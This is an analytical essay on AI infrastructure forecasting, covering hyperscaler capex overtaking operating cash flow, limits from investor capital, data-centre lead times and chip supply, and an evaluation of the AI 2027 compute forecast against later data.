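In June 2026, Epoch AI projected when capex would overtake operating cash flow. This case is harder because the threshold, operating cash flow, was itself growing 23% a year. With capex growing 70% a year, the denominator is ln 1.70 − ln 1.23, or 0.32. The lines were projected to meet about half a year after the last data, so the cash flow line was roughly 18% above the capex line in the first quarter of 2026.

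The companies have since published results for the third quarter, which was the projected date. *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026) lists free cash flow, which is operating cash flow minus capex, for four of the five. The fifth is Oracle, whose quarter ended in August. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026) gives its free cash flow as minus $5.4 billion. Epoch AI had also projected a date for each company.

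| Company | Epoch AI's trend date | Free cash flow, third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | already crossed | −$5.4 billion |
| Amazon | about the second quarter of 2026 | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet | first quarter of 2027 | −$9.1 billion |
| Meta | third quarter of 2027 | −$2.1 billion |
| Microsoft | third quarter of 2028 | +$18.6 billion |
| All five | third quarter of 2026 | −$31.5 billion |

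Capex exceeded operating cash flow in the projected quarter. The companies define free cash flow slightly differently (Meta also subtracts repayments on finance leases), but the $31.5 billion deficit is too large for those differences to turn it into a surplus. For the first nine months of the year, Ehsan finds capex of $556.9 billion and operating cash flow of $542.9 billion, a deficit of $14 billion compared with a surplus of $143.5 billion a year earlier. Since the third quarter alone had a deficit of more than $30 billion, the first half must have ended with a surplus of roughly $17 billion. Capex therefore overtook operating cash flow in the third quarter, or in the second if the whole surplus came from the first. Both quarters are within the range that Epoch AI obtained by varying its data window.

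The growth rates behind the projection were less accurate than the date. 中财网's *AI基建狂飙推高资本开支 自由现金流承压但收入增速亮眼* (2026), a Chinese financial site's summary of brokers' research, reports that cash capex at the four large cloud companies rose 108% in the year to the third quarter, while their operating cash flow rose only 10.4%. Epoch AI's trends implied that capex and cash flow would be about equal by then, but the five companies' capex, roughly $230 billion, was about 16% higher than their cash flow. On those trends, the gap would have taken another five months to grow that large.

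The large errors in both growth rates hardly affected the date because the crossing was only two quarters away. If the 18% gap had closed at the past year's rates instead of the trend rates, it would have taken one quarter instead of two. The same errors would move a distant date much further. If a gap projected to last two and a half years, like Microsoft's, closed twice as fast, it would last only fifteen months.

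The dates for individual companies support this. Alphabet's capex exceeded its operating cash flow in the second quarter of 2026, three quarters ahead of the trend. Search Engine Journal puts capex at $44.9 billion and operating cash flow at $39.1 billion. Semafor's *Alphabet’s free cash flow turns negative* (2026) notes that this had not happened before in Alphabet's 22 years as a public company. Meta's free cash flow turned negative a quarter later (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*), a year ahead of its trend date. Microsoft still has a comfortable surplus, though Ehsan reports that its management expects capex of more than $50 billion this quarter, up from $39.4 billion last quarter.

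One-off payments can also produce a crossing. A $5.2 billion fine paid to the European Union and a buildup of TPU inventory for sale to other companies reduced Alphabet's third-quarter cash flow. Without the fine, its deficit would have been less than half as large.

Seasonal swings can also make single quarters misleading. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon spent $44.2 billion on property and equipment and had operating cash flow of $26.0 billion, calculated by subtraction from figures in Amazon (2026). But it had also run a deficit a year earlier, when it spent $25.0 billion and took in $17.0 billion, and that deficit disappeared over the following quarters. Twelve-month totals remove the seasonal pattern. By that measure, Amazon's free cash flow was still positive in March 2026, at $1.2 billion. Amazon reports that it fell to minus $7.6 billion in June and minus $42.4 billion in September,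 which puts the lasting shift to spending more than operating cash flow in the second quarter, as projected from the trend.

Twelve-month totals lag behind quarterly figures, however. Fitzgerald's total for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still showed a surplus of $62 billion at the end of September, down from $151 billion three months before. Another fall of that size would make it negative by the end of the year. When capex and cash flow both grow steadily, the average of the last four quarters lags the latest quarter by a quarter and a half, so the twelve-month totals cross that much later than the quarterly figures. A projection that capex will overtake cash flow "in the third quarter" is true of that quarter and of the first nine months of the year, but not yet of the last twelve months. Forecasters need to state the period as well as the threshold so that others can check the date.

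A formula with two constant growth rates also treats cash flow and capex as unrelated. The companies are building data centres to earn more, so capex should raise later cash flow, an effect Epoch AI noted it had not modelled. If the new data centres earn enough, cash flow could exceed capex again. If demand falls short, cash flow will be lower, but the companies can cut capex within a few quarters, which would also end the deficit.

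### Thresholds in dollars

Spending can pass a round number such as $3 trillion partly because prices have risen. A forecaster who means $3 trillion at 2026 prices has to raise the threshold each year by the inflation rate *i*, which makes it another moving threshold, with *h* = 1 + *i*. Wachter and Wachter expect cumulative inflation of 8–12% between 2024 and 2027, or roughly 3% a year.

Adjusting the threshold for inflation makes little difference when growth is fast and exponential. The $3 trillion date moves from 2028.6 to 2028.7 in the fit that starts in 2023, and from 2031.2 to 2031.7 in the slower one. The two straight lines never reach the adjusted threshold. If spending rises by $204 billion each year, the gap narrows for about 28 years, to a little over $400 billion, then widens because inflation is by then raising the threshold by more than $204 billion a year. Anyone who expects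 linear growth should convert the data to constant dollars before fitting the line.

If the threshold stands for an amount of computing power, it should be adjusted for the falling price of computing rather than for general inflation. Chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so a given amount of computing takes less money. If $3 trillion means the computing power that this sum would buy in 2026, and if all of the capex went on chips, the exponential that starts in 2023 would reach the threshold after 1.7 years instead of 2.6. This correction moves the date ten months earlier, while the correction for inflation is several times smaller and moves it later.

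Only part of the money buys chips, and the rest buys things with their own prices. Epoch AI notes that rising construction costs make data centre building grow more slowly in real terms than in dollars. The Federal Reserve (2026) also describes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use as a growing constraint and a source of cost pressure, with two Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix, supplying roughly 70% of the world's DRAM, the main type of computer memory. If memory prices rise, hyperscalers will pass a dollar threshold sooner.

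## Limits that could slow growth: money, construction and chip supply

If the hyperscalers' capex kept growing 70% a year from the $1.1 trillion that Wachter and Wachter expect for 2027, it would reach $5.4 trillion in 2030, about 5% of the world's current annual output. The companies' own cash flow no longer covers what they spend, so much of that money would have to come from lenders and investors. Builders and chip makers would also have to keep up. Researchers' estimates of when money, construction or chip supply will slow growth range from 2027 to the mid-2030s.

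### How much money investors have

Heninger's extrapolation in *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* starts from the capital that three AI developers had received by September 2025. OpenAI had about $62 billion (growing 2.2x a year), Anthropic about $30 billion (3.5x) and xAI about $22 billion (3.3x), for a total of about $114 billion. This starting level looks sound, since Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* gives roughly $100 billion for the leading AI companies at about the same time. The difference would move his dates by only about six weeks.

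| July of | Total received by the three | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | $0.78 trillion | US venture capital under management: $1.2 trillion |
| 2030 | $23 trillion | All sovereign wealth funds: $14.3 trillion |
| 2033 | $864 trillion | World wealth: about $500 trillion |

If these trends continue, the total will pass US venture capital towards the end of 2027 and world wealth in early 2033. Heninger gives a slightly earlier date, mid-2027, for passing US venture capital.

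Heninger points out that most of the world's wealth is not available to AI companies, but the exact share has only a modest effect on when the money would run out. If the trends continued, it would run out in early 2031 if investors could put in 10% of the world's wealth, and in spring 2029 if they could put in only 1%. A hundredfold difference in estimates of the available money therefore moves the date by about four years.

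World wealth is not a strict limit on what developers can raise, because the money they spend on chips becomes someone else's income and can be invested again. World GDP, at $111 trillion a year, is a stricter limit. On the same trends, the three companies would raise more than that in the twelve months to early 2032.

None of this shows that a shortage of capital will end the trend. Heninger assumes that the capital companies receive is proportional to what they need, but a company that covers its costs with revenue needs less from investors. In 2025 he could not tell whether revenue was growing faster than capital. Estimates of Anthropic's revenue growth ranged from 2.6x to 11.5x a year, compared with 3.5x for its capital. OpenAI's revenue had been growing 3.2x a year, but the company projected about 1.5x.

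The combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI, meaning recent revenue converted to a yearly rate, rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August, according to *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). Their compute bills are growing more slowly, at about 4x a year for Anthropic and 3x for OpenAI according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's revenue is somewhat overstated relative to OpenAI's, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales through cloud companies while OpenAI counts only its own cut. Revenue growth may have slowed during the year, since the combined run rate nearly doubled in the first quarter and then took about four months to double again.

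### Borrowing against future payments

Developers can also use hardware that others have financed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's expansion. Anthropic announced the expansion in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders committed much of the money before that revenue rose sharply.

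The largest deal provides $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems. A company created for the deal borrows the money, buys the equipment and leases it to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who have a claim on the equipment if the payments stop. Broadcom, which earns money on the TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported $29 billion. Lenders charge 5.75% interest on the largest protected portion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom does not protect. Only part of the difference comes from Broadcom's promise, because the unprotected lenders are also repaid last.

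Another $15.2 billion pays for data centres at five sites, with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. The cloud company Fluidstack rents the space and sublets it to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of the loss if Fluidstack defaults.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute growth. The Broadcom case supports that conclusion for deals of tens of billions of dollars. Broadcom and the lenders hope to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way through 2028. At the first deal's price, the computing systems alone would cost up to $690 billion. If Broadcom guaranteed the same proportion, it would be liable for as much as $580 billion. Its AI chip revenue in a recent quarter was $16.7 billion. Broadcom's liability shrinks as customers pay their leases, and lenders may ask for less protection after a few years of payments.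 Even so, Broadcom seems unlikely to back the whole programme on the original terms.

Long contracts also spread the cost over several years, but the buyer still has to pay it. According to Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026), Anthropic has reportedly agreed to pay Google $200 billion over five years, Amazon $100 billion over ten, and Broadcom $63 billion by 2027. The Google and Amazon contracts alone average $50 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue reportedly reached a rate of $65 billion a year in July, which would cover those two contracts but leave little room for a bad year unless revenue kept growing.

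### What the planned spending assumes

Lenders get their money back only if the hardware earns enough. Wachter and Wachter calculate how much more productive AI must become to make the capital spending of 2024–2027 worthwhile. In their model, companies buy equipment until another dollar's worth would earn only the required return, so the amount worth owning rises in proportion to productivity.

The five hyperscalers spent $155 billion in 2022. If equipment lasts four years and that spending only replaced what wore out, they owned $620 billion worth. Suppose AI then becomes *m* times as productive, so that the companies want *m* times as much equipment. In billions of dollars, they spend

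155 + 620(*m* − 1) + 3 × 155*m*

over four years. The first term replaces a year's wear on the old equipment, the second pays for the expansion, and the third replaces three years' wear on the larger stock. Setting the total equal to the $2,452 billion that the companies have spent or are expected to spend gives *m* = 2.7. If equipment lasted six years instead of four, the same method would give 2.3.

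Managers' spending makes sense only if they expect the 2.7-fold gain, and they could be wrong. Wachter and Wachter note that a bubble like the one in the late 1990s, when telecoms companies laid far too much fibre-optic cable, would produce the same figures. A race in which every company builds for a market that only a few can win would also produce them.

The equation also implies a sharp slowdown. Once the companies own 2.7 times as much equipment, the yearly cost of replacing what wears out rises from $155 billion to about $420 billion. That is less than 40% of the capex expected for 2027, which is near $1.1 trillion. By this reasoning, most of the growth since 2023 is a one-time catch-up, and capex can stay near its 2027 level only if managers expect further jumps in productivity. Wachter and Wachter allow for one such jump in 2029 and another in 2030, each with a 50% probability. They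 chose 50% because it represents the greatest uncertainty, so it is not evidence that the jumps will come.

### Longer waits for larger projects

In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, written for Epoch AI, Second and Ho (2025) argued that growth will slow even if investors are willing to pay. They define lead time as the delay between planning a new AI model and deploying it, and it gets longer as the model's hardware gets more expensive.

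| What the company has to do | Its investment in compute | Lead time in years |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 0.5 |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 |
| Have an existing chip factory upgraded | $30 billion | 2 |
| Have a new chip factory built | $300 billion | 4–5 |

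The estimates come from individual cases. Google's cloud customers need to reserve chips only six hours to three days in advance, while Meta waited six months for 10,000 Nvidia A100s. The machines for upgrading a chip factory take 12–18 months to arrive, and installing them and getting production running smoothly takes several more months. New chip factories in the United States took about two and a half years to build between 2010 and 2020, not counting permits.

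Epoch AI concludes that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. Fitting a straight line to the midpoint of each range, with rented chips at $30 million, gives almost exactly the same figure. Leaving out the new chip factory, the most speculative row, reduces it to about nine months, so the estimate depends heavily on that row. The article is also inconsistent with its own estimate near the end, where it mentions that lead times might rise by "4 months instead of 8 months" per tenfold increase, without explaining where the eight months come from.

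Long lead times slow growth only if investors wait to see what one expansion earns before paying for the next. If they didn't wait and every factory took four years instead of two, companies could order two years earlier and output would grow as before. In an economic model called GATE, the optimal choice is to invest $25 trillion in AI at once. But real investors don't know what they would earn, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, met disbelief when he sought $7 trillion in early 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to fund one expansion at a time, so fewer expansions fit into a decade as each takes longer.

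The article uses OpenAI as an example. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and its compute was growing about 2.2x a year, an estimate based on spending of about $6 billion in mid-2024 and $13 billion in mid-2025. At that rate, OpenAI would own or rent a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to around 2035.

The delay is surprisingly long. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion is a 67-fold increase, or 1.8 tenfold steps, which at a year each should add less than two years. The article explains only that the delays accumulate, but a simple model reproduces its dates. Suppose each round of investment multiplies compute by 2.2 and takes one year at first. After compute has grown by a factor of 10ˣ, a round takes 1 + *ax* years, where *a* is the extra lead time per tenfold increase. The total time is then

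*T* = (*x* + *ax*²/2) / log₁₀ 2.2

With *x* = 1.82, this gives 5.3 years if lead times stay constant (*a* = 0) and 10.2 years if they grow by a year per tenfold increase (*a* = 1). Counting from mid-2025, different assumptions give these dates:

| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Do investors wait for results? | OpenAI reaches $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2030.8 |
| 4 months | Yes | 2032.4 |
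| 1 year | No, projects overlap | 2032.7 |
| 8 months | Yes | 2034.1 |
| 1 year | Yes | 2035.7 |

Three of the five years of delay therefore come from the assumption that investors wait. Anthropic's financing is evidence against that assumption. The lenders committed the whole $34.5 billion before most of the TPUs had arrived, although they release the money in about sixteen instalments as equipment is delivered. Epoch AI acknowledges that better measures of AI's economic value could let investors decide sooner. Its articles on lead times and financing both appeared in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, whose posts give their authors' views rather than the organisation's official position.

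Growth has also been faster than the article assumed. In the model above, OpenAI's compute grows 2.0x in the first year instead of 2.2x, but the company's actual spending on compute has roughly tripled. With a baseline of 3x a year, OpenAI would reach a trillion dollars at 2029.3 without longer lead times and at 2032.8 with them. The fast start shows that the baseline was too low, but it is little evidence about whether lead times will slow growth later, because the curves separate slowly. Even by mid-2028, OpenAI's compute would be less than twice as high with constant 2.2x growth as with the slowed growth.

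### How fast data centres go up

Construction has sometimes been much quicker than the lead-time table suggests. Colossus 1 took 122 days to build, when a site of that size normally took a year or two. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that large sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, with xAI planning to do it in 12 months at Colossus 2. Epoch AI's times exclude planning and permits.

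Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana shows how uncertain such dates are. In 2025, the lead-time article gave its date as late 2029 or 2030. In Epoch AI's later data on individual sites, Hyperion is projected to become the world's largest AI data centre in January 2028, with capacity equal to 3.7 million H100s. The two dates may refer to different stages of construction, but the newer estimate still leaves much less time for the site to grow.

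The same data give some support for a slowdown. Colossus 2 was due to raise the record for the largest site to 1.1 million H100e in July 2026. If the record kept doubling every seven months, or growing about 3.3x a year, it would reach about 6.5 million by January 2028. Hyperion's 3.7 million would mean growth of about 2.2x a year over that period. But lists of planned sites tend to be incomplete, and they are likely to miss the sites that are fastest to build, since a site that takes a year to build may not have been announced yet.

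Better chips make construction less of a constraint because they fit more computing capacity into the same building. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for a single site's power capacity has doubled every ten months, or grown about 2.3x a year, compared with 3.3x for computing capacity. Builders therefore only have to keep up with the slower growth in power capacity.

### Packaging, memory and chip factories

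Customers would buy more computing power if they could get it. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models process, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them.

An AI chip has three main parts. Logic does the calculations, high-bandwidth memory feeds it data, and advanced packaging connects the two on a thin layer of silicon wiring. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the advanced logic and also packages the chips, using a process called CoWoS. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and high-bandwidth memory, but only about 12% of its advanced logic.

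AI chip designers can get more logic chips by outbidding the makers of phones and computers. They could not do the same for packaging and memory, because other buyers had almost none, so output could grow only as fast as suppliers added capacity. TSMC's packaging capacity grew from roughly 14,500 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 37,500 at the end of 2024 (2.6x) and 70,000 at the end of 2025 (1.9x).

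According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory then replaced it. New chips need far more memory. Nvidia's B300 carries 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as the H200. US export controls freed some supply by cutting off Chinese buyers, who had taken an estimated 7 million stacks from Samsung in December 2024 alone, but this was a one-time gain. In the second half of 2025, the four American designers used nearly all the supply. The shortage is so severe that customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and Epoch AI expects it to last through 2027.

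Even with these shortages, chip sales could keep up with their recent trend until 2028. Packaging or memory was short for most of the period in which new computing capacity grew 2.5x a year, so a projection at that rate already accounts for shortages about this severe. Growth would slow if supply became tighter.

A shortage is most likely in logic. Nvidia's Rubin chips use TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process, and AI chips will take up a larger share of the most advanced production. If the four designers doubled their use of advanced logic every year and total supply did not grow, their share would rise from 12% to 100% in about three years, or around 2028. But supply is growing. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC planned to spend up to $56 billion in 2026 to expand capacity. Given the lead times above, upgrades that began in 2026 would add output from about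 2028, and new factories from 2030 or 2031. A logic shortage is therefore most likely between about 2028 and 2030 or 2031.

### Taking a larger share of the chips

Leading AI companies have been able to grow faster than chip production because they started with a small share of the world's compute. If they hold a share *s* and their compute grows by a factor *a* each year while the world's grows by *b*, they will hold all of it after

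*T* = ln(1/*s*) / ln(*a*/*b*)

years. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with 20% at the end of 2025 and grew 4x a year against 3x for the world's stock, they would run out of room in mid-2031. If the world's stock grew only 2.5x a year, the recent rate for new capacity, they would do so in spring 2029. The real limit comes earlier, since other companies need chips too.

The five developers with the most compute are OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs of Google and Meta. Together they probably used somewhat less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If all five quadrupled their compute every year, they would be using all of the world's AI compute in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI has reasonably good evidence of such growth only for OpenAI and Anthropic.

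Some forecasts of a leading company's compute depend on its share of the world's total rising. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that the leading company's compute would grow 40-fold by December 2027. Growth in the world's stock accounts for only about a tenfold increase. Most of the remaining factor of four has to come from a larger share, which the forecast puts at 15–20% for each of the top two or three companies by then. A company with that share could quadruple it at most once.

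Once the leading companies use most of the world's chips, their compute can quadruple each year only if total chip production does too. Even if chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, spending would have to about triple annually. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $3.1 trillion in 2028, $9.5 trillion in 2029 and $29 trillion in 2030, over a quarter of the world's present economic output. This is a strong reason to expect slower compute growth at individual AI companies around the end of the decade. Total chip sales and hyperscaler capex don't grow by taking a share of a larger total, so this argument alone is not a reason to expect them to slow.

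### Nesov's slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) reaches a similar date by following the cost of the largest clusters on which companies train a single model. By Nesov's figures, the computing power of these clusters grows about 160-fold, or 3.55x a year, between the one that trained GPT-4 in 2022 and the one planned for 2026 in Abilene, Texas. Cheaper computation accounts for about 1.4x of this annual growth and higher spending for most of the rest. A leading cluster cost $4–5 billion in 2024, and Nesov put the Abilene cluster at $22–28 billion, so costs were growing about 2.35x a year.

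At that rate a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure borderline plausible and the second out of reach unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Once spending levels off, growth comes only from the falling price of computation and drops from 3.55x a year to 1.4x. Training systems would have grown 2,000-fold in the six years to 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take 22 years, until about 2050.

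Doubling the amount companies can afford to spend delays the start of the slowdown by only ten months. Growth after that is less certain. One commenter on the post split the growth differently, into 1.35x from better chips, 1.65x from higher chip production and 1.5x from a rising share of the chips. The share must eventually stop rising, but production can keep growing. With 1.3x from production and 1.2x from better chips, total growth would be about 1.55x a year, and the second 2,000-fold increase would arrive around 2045. Another commenter objected that chips improve because companies spend more on research every year, so a plateau in spending would slow that improvement too.

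Construction has roughly kept to Nesov's trend so far. Nesov expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equivalent to 1.0–1.25 million H100s, and Epoch AI's site data showed the equivalent of 1.0 million planned for that November. The 2028 system would need the speed of about 15 million H100s, four times Hyperion's planned capacity. No single site now planned would keep up with the trend, though companies could spread training over several sites.

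AI companies have succeeded commercially sooner than participants in the discussion allowed for. Based on today's technology giants, the participants estimated that a company with a mildly useful product and customers worldwide could expect revenue of about $100 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together passed that rate in August 2026, with revenue still more than tripling each year. If such growth continues for a few more years, a $770 billion system in 2030 would be expensive but no longer absurd.

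### Growth that AI pays for itself

All these financial limits would rise if AI made the economy grow much faster. In Wachter and Wachter's scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to cumulative GDP growth by 2030. For an American economy of about $31.5 trillion, that would be $1.6 trillion to $18 trillion of extra output a year.

If capex kept growing 70% a year, it would reach $5.4 trillion in 2030. That is more than three times what AI adds to American output in the lowest scenario, but less than a third of what it adds in the highest. Quadrupling compute every year after 2027 would cost $29 trillion in 2030, more than the added output even in the highest scenario. Faster economic growth could therefore sustain the recent trend in capex for some years, but probably not the growth of individual AI companies' compute.

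Wachter and Wachter derived their scenarios from the investment by assuming it would pay off, so the scenarios cannot show that it will. Revenue is more independent evidence, though some of it comes from customers who are spending investors' money. You and Bye calculate that if the leading AI companies kept tripling their revenue, it would equal today's world economy in about six years. Before then, either their growth will slow or AI will transform the economy.

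## Forecasts built from components, company plans or share prices

A fitted line uses only the past values of the series it extends. Forecasters can also use suppliers' expansion plans, customers' orders and chip makers' share prices. Each kind of evidence requires its own assumptions, and some of the resulting dates are no more reliable than those from a fitted line.

### Multiplying efficiency by production

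Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, published in April 2025, splits the growth of new computing capacity into two factors. Dean expected chip efficiency, or computing speed per unit area of silicon, to grow 1.35x a year. He expected chip production, measured as the total silicon area of the AI chips made each year, to grow 1.65x a year. Multiplying the two gives growth of about 2.2x a year.

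The efficiency factor comes from Epoch AI's historical trend, which Dean checked against Nvidia's plans. Dean expected a Rubin chip to be six times as fast as an H100 on 2.4 times as much silicon. That is a 2.5x gain in speed per unit of silicon over three years, in line with the trend.

To forecast chip production, Dean looked for the bottleneck among silicon wafers, advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory. Wafers were plentiful. Packaging and memory output had each grown about 2.5x in 2024, but suppliers planned for only about 1.6x a year in later years. Dean guessed that they would beat their plans and double output every year, then divided that twofold growth by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

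| AI 2027 forecast | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Production, million H100-sized chips | 5.5 | 9 | 16 | 25 |
| New capacity, million H100e | 5 | 11 | 25 | 60 |
| Total capacity, million H100e | 8.5 | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| AI data centre spending | $270 billion | $400 billion | $600 billion | $1 trillion |

### The forecast against later data

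Dean's forecast of 18 million H100e by the end of 2025 was only 10% below Epoch AI's later estimate of roughly 20 million, because two errors partly cancelled. Dean started from 8.5 million at the end of 2024, while the sales in Epoch AI's January table add up to 6.9 million. Dean also forecast 2.1x growth in total capacity during 2025, but it grew about 2.9x by Epoch AI's figures.

The gap in the starting level came mostly from other companies' chips. Dean estimated Nvidia shipped 1.2 million H100e in 2023, close to Epoch AI's 1.1 million. But Dean assumed Nvidia had only 60% of the market, leaving 0.8 million for everyone else, mainly Google. Epoch AI's table lists 0.2 million for Google. The table leaves out chips sold before 2022 and some competitors' sales before 2024, so Dean's starting level was probably less wrong than it looks.

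The forecast of growth was too low because it underestimated production. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have twice the silicon of an H100 and 2.5 times the speed, so they are 1.25 times as efficient per unit of silicon, almost exactly what Dean expected of the average chip in 2025. Dean also correctly identified the bottlenecks, as Epoch AI found that packaging and memory limited output that year. TSMC's average packaging capacity roughly doubled in 2025, if it rose evenly between the year-end figures given earlier. Doubled production and a 1.35x gain in efficiency give growth of 2.7x, which matches Epoch AI's finding. Dean's guess about suppliers was therefore right, and the forecast would have been better without the deduction for difficulty, though one year's match could be luck.

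The gap has probably widened in 2026. If buyers added about 13 million H100e in 2025 and sales have grown at Epoch AI's rate of 2.5x a year, buyers will add about 33 million in 2026. Total capacity would be about 53 million by the end of 2026, a third more than the forecast. If that growth continued, capacity would pass 100 million around September 2027, only four months ahead of Dean's date.

Spending has also run ahead of Dean's forecast. The hyperscalers own about 71% of the world's AI compute, and about three quarters of their capex goes to AI. Applying both shares to Vanguard's capex totals gives worldwide AI spending of roughly $440 billion in 2025 and $820 billion in 2026, compared with Dean's $400 billion and $600 billion. This estimate is crude, because the hyperscalers' share of compute can differ from their share of spending, but the 2026 gap is large. Spending now looks likely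 to reach $1 trillion in 2027, as Dean projected, or slightly earlier.

Earlier in the year, the forecast's publishers reached a similar verdict in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), concluding that compute growth was mostly on pace, except possibly for the largest training run. They were grading their own work, and seven of their fifteen quantitative predictions were about compute.

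### How errors in the factors combine

Multiplying factors adds their logarithms, so errors in the logarithms add too. If *σ*₁ and *σ*₂ are the typical errors in the logarithms of two growth factors and *ρ* is the correlation between them, the typical error in the logarithm of total growth is

*σ* = √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂² + 2*ρσ*₁*σ*₂)

If efficiency and production growth could each be off by 10%, and the errors are independent, total growth could typically be off by 14%. If both errors have the same cause, total growth could be off by 21% when they go the same way, but they cancel when they go opposite ways. At Dean's growth rate, annual sales take 2.9 years to rise tenfold. With a 14% error, it could take 2.5 to 3.5 years.

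Splitting a total into parts therefore makes a projected date more reliable only if the forecaster knows the parts better than the total. Dean knew what packaging suppliers were planning to build, which a trend line fitted to chip sales could not show. But the efficiency factor was itself an extrapolated trend.

Correlation matters here because faster chips are often harder to make. Dean tried to allow for this by dividing by 1.2. Higher demand can have the opposite effect, since it encourages chip makers to expand production and release new designs sooner.

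Each added factor is another source of error. Dean projected that the leading AI company's compute would grow 3.4x a year, multiplying the world's growth by 1.5x a year for the company's rising share of the total. Dean estimated that OpenAI had 460,000 H100e at the end of 2024, so growth at that rate would have brought it to 1.6 million by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates about 1.7 million. This is a good result for a forecast that multiplies three factors, though it covers only one year.

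The component method can also show why growth might slow at a particular time. Dean estimated that AI chips used at most 3% of TSMC's most advanced wafer production in 2023. If that share had doubled every year, it would have reached 12% in 2025, the same as Epoch AI's estimate of AI chips' share of advanced logic. Dean expected wafers to become scarce after 2027 and production growth to fall to about 1.25x a year. With efficiency still improving 1.35x a year, total growth would drop to 1.7x, and sales would take 4.4 years to grow tenfold instead of 2.9.

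### A slowdown at an unknown date

Dean named a year for the slowdown, whereas Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla (2022), writing for Epoch AI, treated the date as uncertain. They projected the compute used to train the largest AI models. It had doubled about every six months since 2010, compared with about every 20 months in earlier decades. They assumed that growth would eventually return to the slower rate, because spending on training can't outgrow the economy forever.

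To estimate when, they considered how fast computing might get cheaper.

| Scenario | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Fast growth lasts until about | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearish | 12 years | 2030 | 75% |
| Middle | 7 years | 2034 | 20% |
| Bullish | 4 years | 2040 | 5% |

The two more optimistic scenarios also allow a few extra years for gains from specialised chips. The weights are the researchers' best guesses and give an average date of about 2031. Each scenario has its own spread of dates around the central one.

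The change from fast to slow growth is gradual. In year *t*, with a reversion date *R*, the growth rate is

*g* = *g*(fast)ʷ × *g*(slow)¹⁻ʷ, where *w* = exp(−(*t* − 2022)² / 2(*R* − 2022)²)

The weight *w* starts at 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0. The article says it reaches one half at the reversion date, but under the printed formula it is 0.61 then and reaches one half somewhat later. For each of 10,000 simulated paths, the researchers drew a reversion date at random and re-estimated the two growth rates from a random sample of the data.

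The uncertainty grows quickly. The upper end of the 95% interval is about 6 times the lower end for 2025, nearly 600 times for 2030, and about 275,000 times for 2040. The uncertainty in the dates is mainly on the late side. The median date for crossing the researchers' smallest compute threshold is August 2030, with an interval from January 2029 to May 2038. The date can be no earlier than unbroken growth allows, but an early slowdown can delay it by many years.

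Even these wide intervals were too low for 2025. The projection for the largest model that year was about 8 × 10²⁵ calculations, with an upper limit of 1.4 × 10²⁶. xAI's Grok 4, released that year, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI, more than three times the upper limit. Training compute for leading language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, faster than the 4x a year implied by a six-month doubling time. The simulations allowed for small errors in the fast rate, but the only change of trend they allowed for was a slowdown.

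To apply the same idea to capex, suppose the hyperscalers spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, and capex grows 70% a year until the trend breaks and 10% a year afterwards.

| Last year of the fast trend | Capex passes $3 trillion |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 2037.5 |
| 2028 | 2033.0 |
| 2029 or later | 2028.9 |

If a forecaster gives the three cases equal odds, the median date is 2033, four years later than the unbroken trend suggests. If the third case has a 60% chance, the median is still 2028.9. A slight change in the forecaster's opinion can therefore move the date by four years. Including an uncertain break represents the risk better than a single trend line does, but the median date remains sensitive to the odds chosen.

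### What an ideal investor would spend

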